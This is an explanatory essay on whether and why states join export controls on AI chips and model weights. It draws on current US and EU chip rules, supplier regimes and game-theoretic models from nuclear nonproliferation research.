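# Whether states join international export controls on AI chips and model weights

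## What would a state be joining?

An export control is a national rule that requires a government licence before listed goods, software or knowledge leave the country or reach certain users. Most controls concern dual-use items, civilian goods that also have military uses, such as lasers and machine tools. In October 2022 the United States extended its controls to the advanced chips that companies use to train artificial intelligence (AI) models, and to the machines that make them, in order to slow China's progress in both. Several other governments have since adopted their own controls on some of the same items.

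One country's export controls do little if buyers can get the same item elsewhere, and they shift sales to foreign competitors. Casey (2023), in *Export Controls—International Coordination*, a briefing for the US Congress, writes that by 1969 Congress required presidents to consider whether a good was available elsewhere before restricting it and, if so, to coordinate with allies. *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS, quotes an American official who told Reuters after the October 2022 chip rules that unilateral controls would lose effect over time unless other countries joined. "Joining" can mean anything from ratifying a treaty to copying a neighbour's control list.

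### From the list to the licence

Officials write a control list that defines items by their technical properties. An exporter compares its product with the list and, if the product matches, applies for a licence. The licensing office considers the destination, the end user (whoever will finally hold the item) and the intended use, then grants the licence, with or without conditions, or refuses it. Customs officers and investigators deal with exporters who skip the process.

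Lists leave gaps, so governments add other kinds of control. An end-user control requires a licence to send goods to named organisations; the American version, the Entity List, includes Huawei. An end-use or "catch-all" control covers unlisted items when the exporter knows, or has been warned by the authorities, that the buyer plans a forbidden use. The United States also controls services. Its citizens and firms need a licence to help Chinese factories make advanced chips, even when no American product is transferred.

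The EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium's *Multilateral instruments and standards for dual-use export controls* points out that catch-all controls depend heavily on intelligence and on careful exporters. Enforcement can fail badly, as it did with A. Q. Khan. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, acquired centrifuge know-how while working for a subcontractor of a European uranium enrichment company, took it to Pakistan and later supplied other countries. The extent of his network became public only after officials seized a shipment of centrifuge parts on its way to Libya in 2003.

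For AI chips, the main property on the list is total processing performance, or TPP. Under American rules, TPP is the number of trillions of operations a chip can perform each second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers involved. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is roughly 15,800. The European Union controls chips with a TPP of 6,000 or more. Since 20 November 2026, it has also controlled data-centre chips with a TPP between 1,600 and 6,000 if their performance density is at least 5.92, according to the National Law Review's *EU export control list update* (2026). Performance density is TPP divided by the chip's applicable area in square millimetres, so a data-centre chip with a TPP of 3,000 needs a licence if that area is about 500 square millimetres or less.

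Governments keep adjusting the technical thresholds in chip controls because manufacturers design around them. After the US introduced controls in October 2022, Nvidia sold Chinese customers slightly slower chips that, in the US Commerce Department's judgement, trained models nearly as well. The department widened the controls a year later. CSIS notes that the H800 chips on which the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its R1 model had been on legal sale before then.

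### Ways of taking part

A treaty is the most formal arrangement. A government that signs one declares that it means to join, and under the general law of treaties it must not defeat the treaty's purpose in the meantime. The full obligations bind a state only after it has ratified the treaty, usually with its parliament's approval, and the treaty has entered into force. A state that did not sign can accede instead, a single step with the same legal effect as ratification. The drafters set the conditions for entry into force, which may include a certain number of ratifications or, as in the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, ratification by named states.

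Export controls mostly rest on supplier regimes, which are informal groups of exporting states that agree on a common list of controlled items and apply it through their own laws. The four main ones are the Nuclear Suppliers Group, with 48 participating governments; the Australia Group, for chemical and biological items; the Missile Technology Control Regime; and the Wassenaar Arrangement, whose 42 members deal with conventional arms and general dual-use goods. None is a treaty, and their rules are not legally binding. Members decide by consensus, tell one another about licences they have refused, and leave every licensing decision to the exporting government.

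Wassenaar's consensus rule makes members more likely to carry out what they agree, but it also gives each of them, including Russia, a veto. According to CSIS, adding an item to the Wassenaar lists can take up to three years, even in favourable conditions. Wassenaar's founding document also rules out directing the arrangement against any state or group of states, which makes it poorly suited to controls aimed at China.

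A state can apply a regime's rules without being a member, which is called adherence. Three states have formally declared that they follow the missile regime's guidelines and lists, and one has done so for the Australia Group. An adherent does the licensing work but has no vote on what the list contains. Some governments have little choice but to apply the rules as non-members. Taiwan, which most states do not recognise diplomatically, applies the lists of all four regimes and belongs to none of them.

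Parallel national controls need no common regime. Several states adopt similar rules under their own laws, sometimes after private talks, and each can change its rules alone. The European Union's arrangement falls between parallel controls and a common regime. In January 2024 the European Commission, citing reports that Russia had blocked new entries at Wassenaar, proposed that member states commit themselves to controlling those items anyway. Member states made such commitments in May 2025 and again in April 2026, and the Commission put the chips and chipmaking tools into a separate series of EU-only entries. Norway, which is not an EU member, implements the EU list in its own regulation, as Mondaq's *EU Updates Annex I To The Dual-use Regulation* (2026) explains.

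A state that joins nothing may still find its companies subject to another government's rules. An extraterritorial rule is a national control that applies to foreign-made goods because they contain, or were made with, the controlling state's technology. The main American example is the foreign direct product rule. Under its December 2024 version, foreign chipmaking equipment falls under American control if it contains any American-origin chip, and a chip made on American machines counts as American. In CSIS's reading, that definition covers effectively every chip on earth. Under a November 2026 rule, chips already installed in a foreign data centre can need new American authorisation if the operator changes who uses them, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). The host government has agreed to nothing in such a case, so its companies'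 compliance is poor evidence of its own policy.

### Joining is not complying

Because the regimes rely on national law to implement controls, membership is weak evidence that a state enforces them. Casey describes compliance with the Wassenaar lists as voluntary. A member can copy the list into its statutes but staff no office to enforce it, while a state that adheres to the list without being a member may enforce it strictly. Signing a treaty doesn't guarantee compliance either, since a government may never ratify it, or may ratify it and then violate it.

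States can also be bound without joining anything. United Nations Security Council Resolution 1540, adopted in 2004 after the Khan affair, requires every UN member to maintain controls on materials related to nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. The EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium credits the resolution, and the assistance programmes that followed, with significantly increasing the number and strength of national control systems. No comparable resolution covers AI chips.

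States join and comply for different reasons. Whether a state joins depends on what it expects to gain and on whether existing members will admit it. The regimes admit newcomers by consensus, so an absent state may be a holdout, meaning one that could join but does not, or an applicant that a member vetoed. Compliance depends on what the state later loses by following the rules, how competent its officials are, and how likely others are to notice a breach. CSIS found that America's allies generally have the legal power to control chips and chipmaking tools outside the regimes, so missing laws alone cannot explain their failure to match American rules. CSIS also points to enforcement capacity and willingness.

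### Three different bargains

The legal form also does not determine who gives up what, and to whom. When suppliers deny goods to a target state, they give up sales and the target has no say. During the Cold War, most NATO members, along with Japan and Australia, used the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom) to coordinate what they would withhold from the Soviet bloc and China. A denial arrangement fails if any important supplier sells the item or if the target learns to make it.

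Buyers that accept conditions are in a different position, because they get the goods in return. Since 1992 the Nuclear Suppliers Group has required states that receive its most sensitive items to have a full-scope safeguards agreement, which opens their nuclear activities to international inspection. The American chip rules set a milder condition by requiring foreign data centres to check who owns their customers. A buyer has reason to accept such conditions as long as nobody offers a comparable product on easier terms.

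Rivals that agree to limit themselves face a harder problem than states that agree to deny technology to others. A shared limit, such as a nuclear test ban or a cap on training compute (the computation used to train a model), restricts what each party does at home, and each has to worry that the other will cheat. Such an agreement achieves little unless the state causing the concern joins, whereas a denial arrangement deliberately excludes that state.

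Evidence about whether states will join one kind of agreement is a poor guide to whether they will join another. Japan's willingness to withhold chipmaking tools from China is almost no evidence of China's willingness to cap its own training runs, and an agreement to withhold those tools may well make the cap harder to negotiate. VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) reported that when ten states signed an American-led accord on AI supply chains in November 2026, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson responded that China opposed closed and exclusive groupings in the field.

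### Who supplies what

A state's place in the supply chain determines what it can bring to any of these bargains. The United States leads in chip design, but CSIS lists the Netherlands, Germany, South Korea, Japan and Taiwan as controlling other bottlenecks. CSIS also cites an estimate by the consulting firm Accenture that the inputs to a typical chip could cross borders 70 times or more before the product reaches its final customer.

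| Part of the chain | Where the main holders are | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Chip design | United States; China is building its own | Nvidia; Huawei |
| Fabrication of advanced chips | Taiwan, followed by South Korea | TSMC; Samsung |
| High-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to AI chips | South Korea, United States | SK Hynix and Samsung; Micron |
| Chipmaking tools | Netherlands, Japan, United States, with German optics and lasers | ASML, the only maker of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines |
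| Data centres | United States and China, with growing hosts elsewhere | Malaysia, Singapore, United Arab Emirates |
| Frontier models (the most capable at a given time) | United States, China | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google; DeepSeek |
| Critical minerals | China | Rare earths, gallium, germanium |

The Netherlands can block exports of one indispensable machine but has few frontier models to protect. The Emirates can offer land, electricity and money, but they depend on imported chips. China appears in the table both as the main target of export controls and as a supplier with controls of its own. It banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, then suspended the ban until late November 2026, according to NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*. China has also given itself legal powers similar to the American ones, including extraterritorial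 reach.

### Why chips are easier to control than weights

Advanced chips come from a small number of factories, and training a leading model takes thousands of these chips. Officials can count them, ask where they went and stop shipments at a border. Smugglers get some through, but they can't make copies of the chips they move.

Model weights are the numbers that a model learns in training. Anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model. A model with 700 billion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up about 700 gigabytes, which fits on a portable drive and can be sent over a ten-gigabit-per-second connection in under ten minutes. The copy works as well as the original, and nobody can recall it. With an open-weight model, which its developer publishes for anyone to download, there is no shipment to license. Chip controls still put some limit on the use of weights, because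 anyone who steals or downloads them needs hardware to run the model at scale.

A customer can use advanced chips without importing them by renting computing power from a data centre abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that runs American dual-use controls, used to advise that renting out computing capacity fell outside its rules, since the provider ships nothing to the user. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes the November 2026 rule as a significant exception to that guidance. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre that gives companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, or in certain other countries, access to more than 12 million TPP in total. TechCrunch calculated that this is about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets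 Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

The same November 2026 rule, however, loosened controls on model weights. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) records that it took weights off the American control list and removed the matching extraterritorial rule. The outgoing Biden administration had introduced both measures in January 2025, as part of a wider regulation that had never been enforced.

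### What exists in late 2026

As of the end of 2026, there is no multilateral regime dedicated to AI training compute or model weights for a state to join.

The nearest candidate is the San Francisco Declaration of 15 November 2026, which the United States signed with Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom. All ten take part in Pax Silica, an American initiative on technology supply chains. Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) reprints the declaration, which sets out a common understanding of which technologies and infrastructure need protection and proposes five working groups. It contains no control list and no licensing requirement, and its mention of enforcement refers to the participants' "respective policies". Taiwan and the Netherlands were not among the ten, although Korea JoongAng Daily's *Seoul joins U.S.-led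 AI pact as Washington rallies allies before Trump-Xi talks* reports that the American official in charge expected the Dutch, Germans and Swedes to sign within days. The working groups might one day draft a common list, but for now the declaration is a statement of shared purpose, and each signatory keeps its own controls.

The United States and China have agreed on even less. After meeting Xi Jinping in Shenzhen that same week, Donald Trump announced that the two would set up "joint guardrails" on AI, but WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no further detail on their content, timing or application. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, and that this would not affect the competition between their countries (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military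 AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). That promise covers the use of AI in war and sets no limit on chips or training. In September, the two governments had also discussed an emergency channel for reporting serious AI incidents to each other, but VOA reported days before the summit that it was not yet working.

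## What does a state gain and lose by joining?

Political scientists often model participation as a comparison of what a state gains and loses by joining. The main loss, called the compliance cost, is what the state gives up by keeping the rules: sales, military options, secrecy or independence. In return, it may be safer because other states show restraint, avoid punishment for staying out, or receive a side payment, which is a benefit others offer it for joining, such as easier licences or a security guarantee. These models treat each government as a single actor and leave out quarrels between its ministries and its exporters, but they can still explain why a state refuses an arrangement whose purpose it supports.

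### Two sellers and one buyer

Suppose two states, A and B, can each sell a controlled item to a target state. The numbers are invented. A sole seller earns 10, and if both sell, each earns 5. If the target gets the item from anyone, A loses 12 in security and B, which is less exposed, loses 6.

| | A's payoff | B's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Both refuse | 0 | 0 |
| Only A sells | −2 | −6 |
| Only B sells | −12 | 4 |
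| Both sell | −7 | −1 |

If A refuses, B gets 4 by selling and 0 by refusing. If A sells, the target has the item anyway, and B loses 1 by selling but 6 by refusing. So B sells regardless of what A does. A would rather refuse if B also refused, since selling alone leaves A with −2. But A knows that B will sell, which means A loses 7 by selling and 12 by refusing. Both therefore sell, leaving A with −7 and B with −1, although each would have done better if both had refused.

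Now suppose A offers B easier licences for A's technology on condition that B stops selling to the target. The licences add 5 to B's payoff and take 1 from A's. As long as A refuses to sell, B gets 5 by refusing and 4 by selling, so it refuses. A finishes with −1 rather than −7.

A penalty can produce the same restraint. If A can take 5 from B whenever B sells, then selling alone brings B −1 instead of 4, so B prefers to refuse, and both states end up with 0. An extraterritorial rule can work as such a penalty because it lets A cut B's companies off from inputs they need. A gives up less with the penalty than with the licences, but B ends up 5 worse off and has a reason to look for inputs beyond A's reach.

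Whether the licences and the penalty work depends on what B expects. If B expects A to keep selling, each leaves B indifferent between selling and refusing, so A must first make its own restraint believable. An offer also will not change B's choice if B expects to receive the benefit whether or not it refuses to sell. In a roundtable on Nicholas Miller's book *Stopping the Bomb* (Saunders, Coe and colleagues, 2019), the political scientist Andrew Coe gives this as the reason American inducements failed to stop the French and Pakistani nuclear programmes. Miller argues that American sanctions work when the threat is credible and the other state depends heavily on the United States.

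A could also try to persuade B that B's own security loss is 12 rather than 6. B would then expect selling alone to bring it −2, and would refuse to sell as long as A also refused. None of these solutions works if a third supplier sells regardless.

### One treaty or many deals

The founders of a regime that needs dozens of members must decide whether to offer every state the same terms or bargain with each one separately. *Multilateralism, Bilateralism, and Exclusion in the Nuclear Proliferation Regime* (Verdier 2008) models this choice for the 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which recognises five nuclear-weapon states and commits all other members not to acquire nuclear weapons.

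Verdier treats the existing nuclear powers as a single player that makes offers. The remaining states come in pairs of local rivals, such as Brazil and Argentina. Let z be the intensity of a rivalry and c the cost of building nuclear weapons. A state that arms alone gets z − c, while its unarmed rival gets −z. If both arm, each gets −c, and if neither does, each gets 0. Arming therefore makes a state better off by z − c whatever its rival does, and the state gives up this net gain if it joins the treaty.

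The founders can offer a reward *a* for joining, threaten a sanction *d* against states that stay out, and threaten a punishment *s* for members caught cheating. A state joins and complies only if *a* + *d* is at least its net loss from joining, z − c. To deter cheating, the punishment must be at least *s* = *d* + (z − c) × q/(1 − q), where q is the chance that a cheat escapes detection. For example, a state with a net loss of 5 that faces a sanction of 2 for staying out needs a reward of 3. If inspectors catch half of all cheats, the punishment has to be 7; if they catch only one in five, it has to be 22. Worse inspection therefore means the founders must do more to keep reluctant members compliant, so they exclude more of them.

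Under a uniform treaty, the founders have to pay every member what the most reluctant one demands, so they overpay all the others. With tailored deals, they pay each state only what it needs to join, but they have to negotiate each deal separately. In a simple example without sanctions, ten states have compliance costs from 1 to 10, each negotiation costs the founders 2.5, and each state's membership is worth 10 to them.

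A treaty that pays 3 to each of the three states that are cheapest to recruit costs the founders 9, plus the cost of one negotiation. Adding a fourth state to the treaty would mean paying every member 4, at an extra cost of 7. A separate deal with that state costs 6.5, so the founders use separate deals for the fourth state and those after it. The seventh state costs 9.5, slightly less than its membership is worth. The eighth would cost 10.5, so the founders leave it out, along with the ninth and tenth.

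Verdier's full model follows the same pattern. States with low compliance costs join on the treaty's terms, states with moderate costs also need tailored bribes or threats, and states with high costs stay outside. The founders punish these outsiders even though this won't make them join, because the threat of punishment reduces what other states can demand.

The historical sorting fits reasonably well. Mexico, Senegal and Morocco had no serious rival to arm against and ratified the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty quickly, which gave them access to American fuel for research reactors. After the Soviet Union collapsed, bringing in Belarus, Ukraine and Kazakhstan took American mediation and money. India, Israel and Pakistan never signed. India demanded that the nuclear powers disarm, and Verdier argues that meeting that demand would have weakened the security guarantees that kept the middling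 states in.

He also tested the argument against the dates on which states ratified the treaty. His main model covers 157 countries and estimates how various factors changed the rate at which the remaining states ratified. A country in an enduring rivalry, defined as six militarised disputes with the same state within twenty years, ratified at a rate 41 percent lower than a similar country without one. A defence guarantee from the United States or the Soviet Union raised the rate by 71 percent. Richer and more populous countries, which could better afford a weapons programme, ratified more slowly. The number of states that had already joined made no noticeable difference, which counts against the idea that governments join to conform.

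These estimates call for some caution. The Rio Pact commits the United States to defend Latin America, but its members were slow to ratify, and Verdier has no ready explanation for this. Neither past hostility with neighbours nor a superpower guarantee had a statistically significant effect until he separated these states from other allies. Superpowers also chose which states to protect, so part of the 71 percent may reflect the kind of state that gets a guarantee.

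States ratified at about half the usual rate between 1977 and 1991, when the main nuclear suppliers disagreed about what to sell. Verdier infers that states have less reason to join when the founders cannot keep outsiders out of the market. That is plausible, and it matters for any arrangement on chips, but the suppliers reunited just as the Cold War ended, so his data cannot show whether their disagreement or the Cold War slowed ratification.

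### Why two enemies enforced the same rule

Verdier assumes that the nuclear powers acted together but does not model why. Coe and Vaynman (2015) offer a reason in *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime*. In the 1950s each superpower saw advantages in letting selected clients acquire nuclear weapons. But if one armed its clients, the other could do the same, and neither would be much ahead. Both would also lose influence over allies that no longer needed their protection, as the United States found with France and the Soviet Union with China. Each was therefore better off opposing new nuclear states everywhere, including among its own clients, provided the other did too.

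The theory combines two older accounts of the NPT. One describes a grand bargain, in which states gave up nuclear weapons in exchange for peaceful nuclear technology and a promise of disarmament. The other describes a cartel that the superpowers imposed on everyone else. Coe and Vaynman argue that neither account is sufficient alone. Most states preferred a world with few nuclear powers and would comply willingly if they could count on others to do so. A few wanted the weapons regardless, so the superpowers had to coerce them, which was feasible only because these states were so few.

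Coe and Vaynman call the arrangement collusion because the superpowers reached it in private, sometimes disguised it, and made other states bear the burden. They document it in the negotiation of the treaty and report that a data set of superpower reactions to states that failed to join or comply supports the theory. In the roundtable with Saunders and colleagues, Coe adds that the United States opposed nuclear weapons for every state after the mid-1960s, even for states it merely suspected of interest. He also points to President Kennedy's worry that Israel's reactor might lead Egypt to ask the Soviet Union for help with nuclear weapons, which is the reaction the theory predicts.

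In *Article Review Forum 68*, Maddux and Macdonald (2017) and three fellow reviewers generally admired the argument, but the historian Leopoldo Nuti disputed its account of the cause. He argues that the superpowers changed course because the Soviet Union had become able to strike the United States, and both then needed to stabilise Europe. He thinks Moscow worried mainly about a nuclear West Germany, and that trouble with China was secondary. The historian Elisabeth Roehrlich asked how the theory accounts for earlier cooperation, since the superpowers had already worked together to create the International Atomic Energy Agency in the 1950s and to conclude the Partial Test Ban Treaty in 1963.

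Nuti also doubted that the superpowers enforced the rule consistently. The Soviet Union did not criticise India's nuclear test in 1974. By then West Germany had ratified the NPT, and a nuclear India looked useful against China. The United States gave Pakistan military aid after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, although it knew of Pakistan's nuclear programme. These exceptions are hard to reconcile with a claim of uniform opposition, but they are weaker evidence against the narrower claim that each superpower stopped promoting nuclear weapons among its own clients because it expected the other to respond in kind.

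Miller argues instead that China's 1964 nuclear test convinced American officials that one new nuclear state would lead to many more. Coe replies that the Kennedy administration had begun to discourage its allies from acquiring nuclear weapons in 1961, after France's first test and before China's. Both explanations may be partly right, since officials could have feared both further proliferation among allies and a Soviet response.

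The theory explains enforcement by two superpowers, and Julia Macdonald asked whether a rising China would want to collude with the United States as the Soviet Union had. The article *Durable institution under fire?* is pessimistic about the treaty's prospects among several great powers, arguing that cooperation becomes harder as the number of relevant powers grows and their interests diverge. The Quincy Institute, an American think tank, warns in a policy brief of a three-way arms race that would push other states towards nuclear weapons, though it holds that the superpowers still have good reason to cooperate.

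Even if Coe and Vaynman are right, the superpowers agreed mainly on a limit for other states. Both kept their arsenals, and Verdier notes that neither delivered the disarmament the treaty promised, so their cooperation is weak evidence that rivals will accept a shared limit.

### Reasons to wait

A state that expects to gain from an arrangement may still prefer not to join yet, because it hopes to free-ride, or benefit from other states' restraint without restricting its own exports. Suppose ten suppliers each give up 3 in sales to keep an item from a target, and each supplier's sale would reduce everyone's security by 1. A supplier that sells while the others hold back gains a net 2. If all ten sell, each earns 3 in sales but loses 10 in security.

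For this reason, *Durable institution under fire?* favours the widest possible membership over the smallest group that could make a regime work. Wide membership also reassures governments that fear being bound when a rival is not. The article's example is the United States, which refused to join the Kyoto Protocol on climate change because China did not face similar emissions limits.

Other states wait because they want a better offer. In the example of A and B, B accepts anything worth more than 4. If A had to pay in money instead of licences, it would pay up to 7 to avoid the outcome in which both sell, so B has a reason to hold out for close to 7. A loses 7 in each round of delay and B loses only 1, so B can wait longer. Verdier's model rules out this haggling because it assumes that the founders know every state's compliance cost and make a single offer. In real negotiations a state can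 exaggerate its costs, and if founders reward the last holdouts generously, the next group of states learns to delay.

A government also has more reason to spend years bargaining over terms that will bind it for decades than over controls it can revise next year.

A third motive is to keep an option open. Suppose a state gains 2 from joining if it never needs the weapon or the sale it gives up, and loses 8 if it does. If the chance of needing it is 10 percent, joining now is worth 1 on average. If the state can wait until it knows, and join only if it does not need the option, the average is 1.8. It should therefore wait unless it loses more than 0.8 from the delay itself. Sweden was in a similar position in 1963, when its prime minister, Tage Erlander, told the United States that Sweden could build nuclear weapons quickly and did not want to, but that the decision would depend on West Germany.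 This motive is weaker when members can leave the arrangement easily, because they can then recover the option later.

Waiting also lets a state see how well an arrangement works. Kaplow (2014) argues that members use a regime's track record to judge what to expect of it, and that they give the record more weight when their own outcomes depend heavily on whether others comply. His subject is compliance after joining, but an undecided government can learn from the same record. In separate work, Kaplow stresses that states nearly always have discretion over whether and how they punish violations, and that enforcers infer a state's preferences partly from which related agreements it has joined. A state that joins none of them therefore loses a way to show that its intentions are harmless.

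### Does joining change what states do?

If states join when they give up little by joining, a long list of members is weak evidence of the regime's effect, which is known as the selection problem. Suppose a treaty has 100 members and 95 of them comply, but 90 never wanted the forbidden weapon. The five violators are then half of the ten members whose behaviour the treaty could have changed, and the other five may have complied for reasons of their own.

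The NPT is open to this objection. Verdier found that the factors that predict whether a state joins are mostly those that earlier studies had used to predict whether it seeks nuclear weapons, and he suggests that the two decisions can be viewed as one. *The Role of Detection in Nuclear Non-Proliferation Regime* notes that delegates at the treaty's review conferences judge its health by the number of nuclear-armed states. That number, currently nine, doesn't show how many there would have been without the treaty.

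One way to test whether joining a treaty changes a state's behavior is to compare members with non-members that were equally inclined to comply beforehand. *Durable institution under fire?* cites research by Yonatan Lupu and Matthew Fuhrmann finding that joining often has a causal effect on compliance, in human rights as well as nuclear weapons. The strength of such a finding depends on how well researchers can measure a state's earlier intentions, which governments have reason to hide.

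Selection can also make a regime look weaker than it is. Miller counted 22 cases in which the United States imposed sanctions on a nuclear weapons programme that had already started, and the sanctions succeeded in only three. But the states most vulnerable to sanctions tended not to start programmes at all, as Fuhrmann explains in his contribution to Saunders and colleagues. The states that went ahead had already decided they could bear the punishment. Miller's count therefore excludes the governments that the threat of sanctions deterred from starting.

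Another reply, from Coe and Vaynman's theory, is that a regime can itself reduce what a state gives up by joining. A state gives up less by renouncing nuclear weapons if its neighbours have renounced them too, and the neighbours may have done so because the superpowers would otherwise have stopped them from getting the weapons. If so, many states that seem to have given up little by joining would have wanted the weapons without the treaty. Verdier's data offer modest support, since countries ratified somewhat faster when their neighbours had ratified, although the result is marginally significant.

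Despite these replies, the number of members is not a good measure of success. States that joined even though they had the means and a motive to stay out are more informative, especially if they joined after the terms or penalties changed. Japan, Italy and South Korea, which all signed the NPT and then took years to ratify it, are better tests than dozens of states that had nothing to give up.

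## How does seeing another state as hostile change the choice?

Perceived hostility is a state's estimate of how likely another state is to harm it or exploit its restraint. Its effect depends on whether the hostile state is part of the arrangement. Members have a reason to stick together if they fear a state outside it, as CoCom's members feared the Soviet Union. But if the feared state is a party to the arrangement, others have a reason to stay out, because it may cheat while they follow the rules.

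### An enemy outside the group

In the earlier example of two suppliers, B was willing to hold back alongside A once it put its own security loss at 12 rather than 6. A shared enemy can therefore lead B to hold back, as a licence or a penalty can, but without any loss to A.

But a hostile target can also punish B for joining. Even with the higher loss, B gains only 2 by refusing to sell instead of selling alone, so a threat to cut off minerals worth 3 to B is enough to make it sell again. States that are next to a hostile power, or trade heavily with it, often have the strongest reason to join and the most to lose if it retaliates.

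Joining the controls may also make the target more hostile. The target can't be sure whether the group wants to keep one item from it or to weaken it generally, and it may prepare for the worse case. In *Trust Building, Trust Breaking*, a 2001 article on NATO enlargement, the political scientist Andrew Kydd argued that admitting new members could build trust among the allies but break it with Russia. Vaynman, in *Enemies in Agreement*, a 2026 book on arms control, notes Kydd's finding that decisions about whom to admit affect cooperation mostly when states are very uncertain about each other. Withholding chipmaking tools from China could likewise make it warier of a cap on training compute.

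### The security dilemma

Two states can end up in an arms race even if neither wants to attack the other. Each builds weapons to protect itself, but the other can't tell that they are for defence and builds more in response. This problem is known as the security dilemma. In a 1978 article on the problem, the American political scientist Robert Jervis argued that cooperation is easier when weapons for attack look different from weapons for defence, because a state can then protect itself without alarming its neighbours.

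Suppose a state is deciding whether to restrain itself under an agreement with a rival. A trustworthy rival will keep the agreement and a hostile one will cheat. With invented numbers, the state's payoffs are:

| | Rival is trustworthy | Rival is hostile |
|---|---|---|
| State restrains itself | 10 | −20 |
| State races | 6 | 0 |

Let p be the state's estimate of the chance that the rival is trustworthy. Restraint is worth 10p − 20(1 − p) on average, and racing is worth 6p. Restraint is better only if 24p is more than 20, so p must be above 0.83.

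This state would rather not cheat, since it gets 10 from mutual restraint and only 6 from racing a restrained rival. But it will race if it sees more than a one-in-six chance that the rival is hostile. If the rival has the same payoffs and each state is 80 percent sure that the other isn't hostile, both will race and get 0.

The threshold rises with the damage cheating could do. If being cheated meant a loss of 100 instead of 20, p would have to exceed 0.96. A state that expects a technology to decide the next war would need to be almost certain that its rival would comply before accepting a limit it could not check.

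### Costly reassurance

A rival can try to raise p by showing that it is trustworthy. Friendly statements do little, because a hostile state would make them too. Kydd proposes costly reassurance, a gesture that a trustworthy state would make but a hostile one would not.

In the example, a trustworthy rival gains 10 by moving from a race to mutual restraint. Suppose a hostile rival would gain 8 by cheating a state that restrains itself. Only the trustworthy rival would then come out ahead after a gesture that loses it 9, such as scrapping useful weapons, so a state that sees the gesture can raise p almost to 1. Reassurance is harder when the gain from cheating is larger. If the hostile rival stood to gain 15, the gesture would have to lose its maker more than 15, and the trustworthy rival would not make it either.

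Kydd applied this reasoning to the end of the Cold War, when the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev accepted troop and missile cuts that a government planning to attack Western Europe would have avoided.

A state's behaviour can also lower p. The Quincy Institute reports an argument that the United States has eroded Russian and Chinese trust in its commitments by leaving the Iran nuclear deal in 2018, withdrawing from a missile treaty with Russia in 2019 and bombing Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025.

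### Inspection helps until it shows too much

Inspections can also protect a state against a rival it distrusts. Suppose inspectors would catch cheating early enough for the state to resume its own programme, so that it loses 4 instead of 20 if the rival cheats. Restraint is then worth 10p − 4(1 − p), and the threshold falls from 0.83 to 0.5. If inspectors caught cheating so early that the state lost nothing, restraint would be worthwhile at any p above zero.

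Inspectors also see things that have nothing to do with the agreement. If this exposes secrets worth 2, whether or not the rival is trustworthy, the threshold rises back to 0.75. If the secrets are worth 4, no level of trust is high enough.

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, use this trade-off between transparency and security to explain why states spend so much on weapons instead of agreeing on limits and saving the money. They argue that fear of secret cheating doesn't fully explain this, because a state can prove its compliance by letting the other side inspect. With good enough monitoring, even a hostile rival would not benefit from cheating, so trust would be unnecessary. A hostile rival always cheats in the worked example, but in their model it decides whether to cheat, so monitoring can deter cheating as well as limit the damage.

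In their main model, one state may arm and another watches it, though they report similar results when both can arm. A workable deal needs transparency, meaning the watching state is likely enough to detect cheating that the other state gains nothing by trying. It also needs security, meaning the watching state doesn't learn so much that it would rather attack, or build up its own forces, than keep the deal.

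If we leave out the discounting of future payoffs, the transparency requirement is [λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k. Here λ is the chance that an attempt to arm succeeds within one period, and τ is the chance that the other state detects an attempt that has not yet succeeded. S is what the deal saves the two sides, G is what the cheating state gains by having the weapons rather than being punished, and k is the cost of the attempt. λ appears on the left because successful arming also becomes known and ends the deal.

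If S is 10, G is 30 and k is 1, τ must be at least 0.375 when an attempt has a 20 percent chance of success, and at least 0.71 when the chance is 30 percent. The faster a state can arm, the more closely the other side has to watch it, and the more inspectors are likely to learn.

Iraq is the starkest of Coe and Vaynman's cases. After the 1991 Gulf War, the United States demanded proof that Iraq had given up its weapons of mass destruction while trying to bring down Saddam Hussein. Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996, although it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. It kept obstructing inspectors, mostly at Saddam's palaces and at the Special Security Office, which both hid the weapons programmes and guarded Saddam. In captured recordings, Saddam and senior officials discuss whether admitting the inspectors would endanger the regime. They had reason to worry, since the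 CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with coup plotters. American officials took Iraq's refusals as a sign of hidden weapons, so its efforts to protect the regime made it look more hostile.

The great powers faced a milder version of the problem between the world wars. They limited large warships without inspections, in treaties signed at Washington in 1922 and London in 1930, because a battleship takes years to build in a yard that spies can watch. They failed to limit armies and aircraft. Factories could switch quickly from civilian to military planes, and only inspectors could have checked what they were making.

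Inspection can harm a state even when only a friendly state learns its secrets. Britain opposed inspection partly because its stocks of war material had run dangerously low. Ministers feared that France would see this and stop relying on Britain's promise to defend it against Germany.

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, signed by the United States and the Soviet Union in December 1987, became possible when negotiators found a less revealing way to inspect. The treaty banned land-based intermediate-range missiles, which travel on mobile launchers and can evade satellite detection. In the first round of talks, the United States proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then concluded that it could not accept Soviet inspectors on the same terms. In the second round, it proposed access to a single production facility, with a sensor that would identify a banned missile without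 revealing the design of permitted ones.

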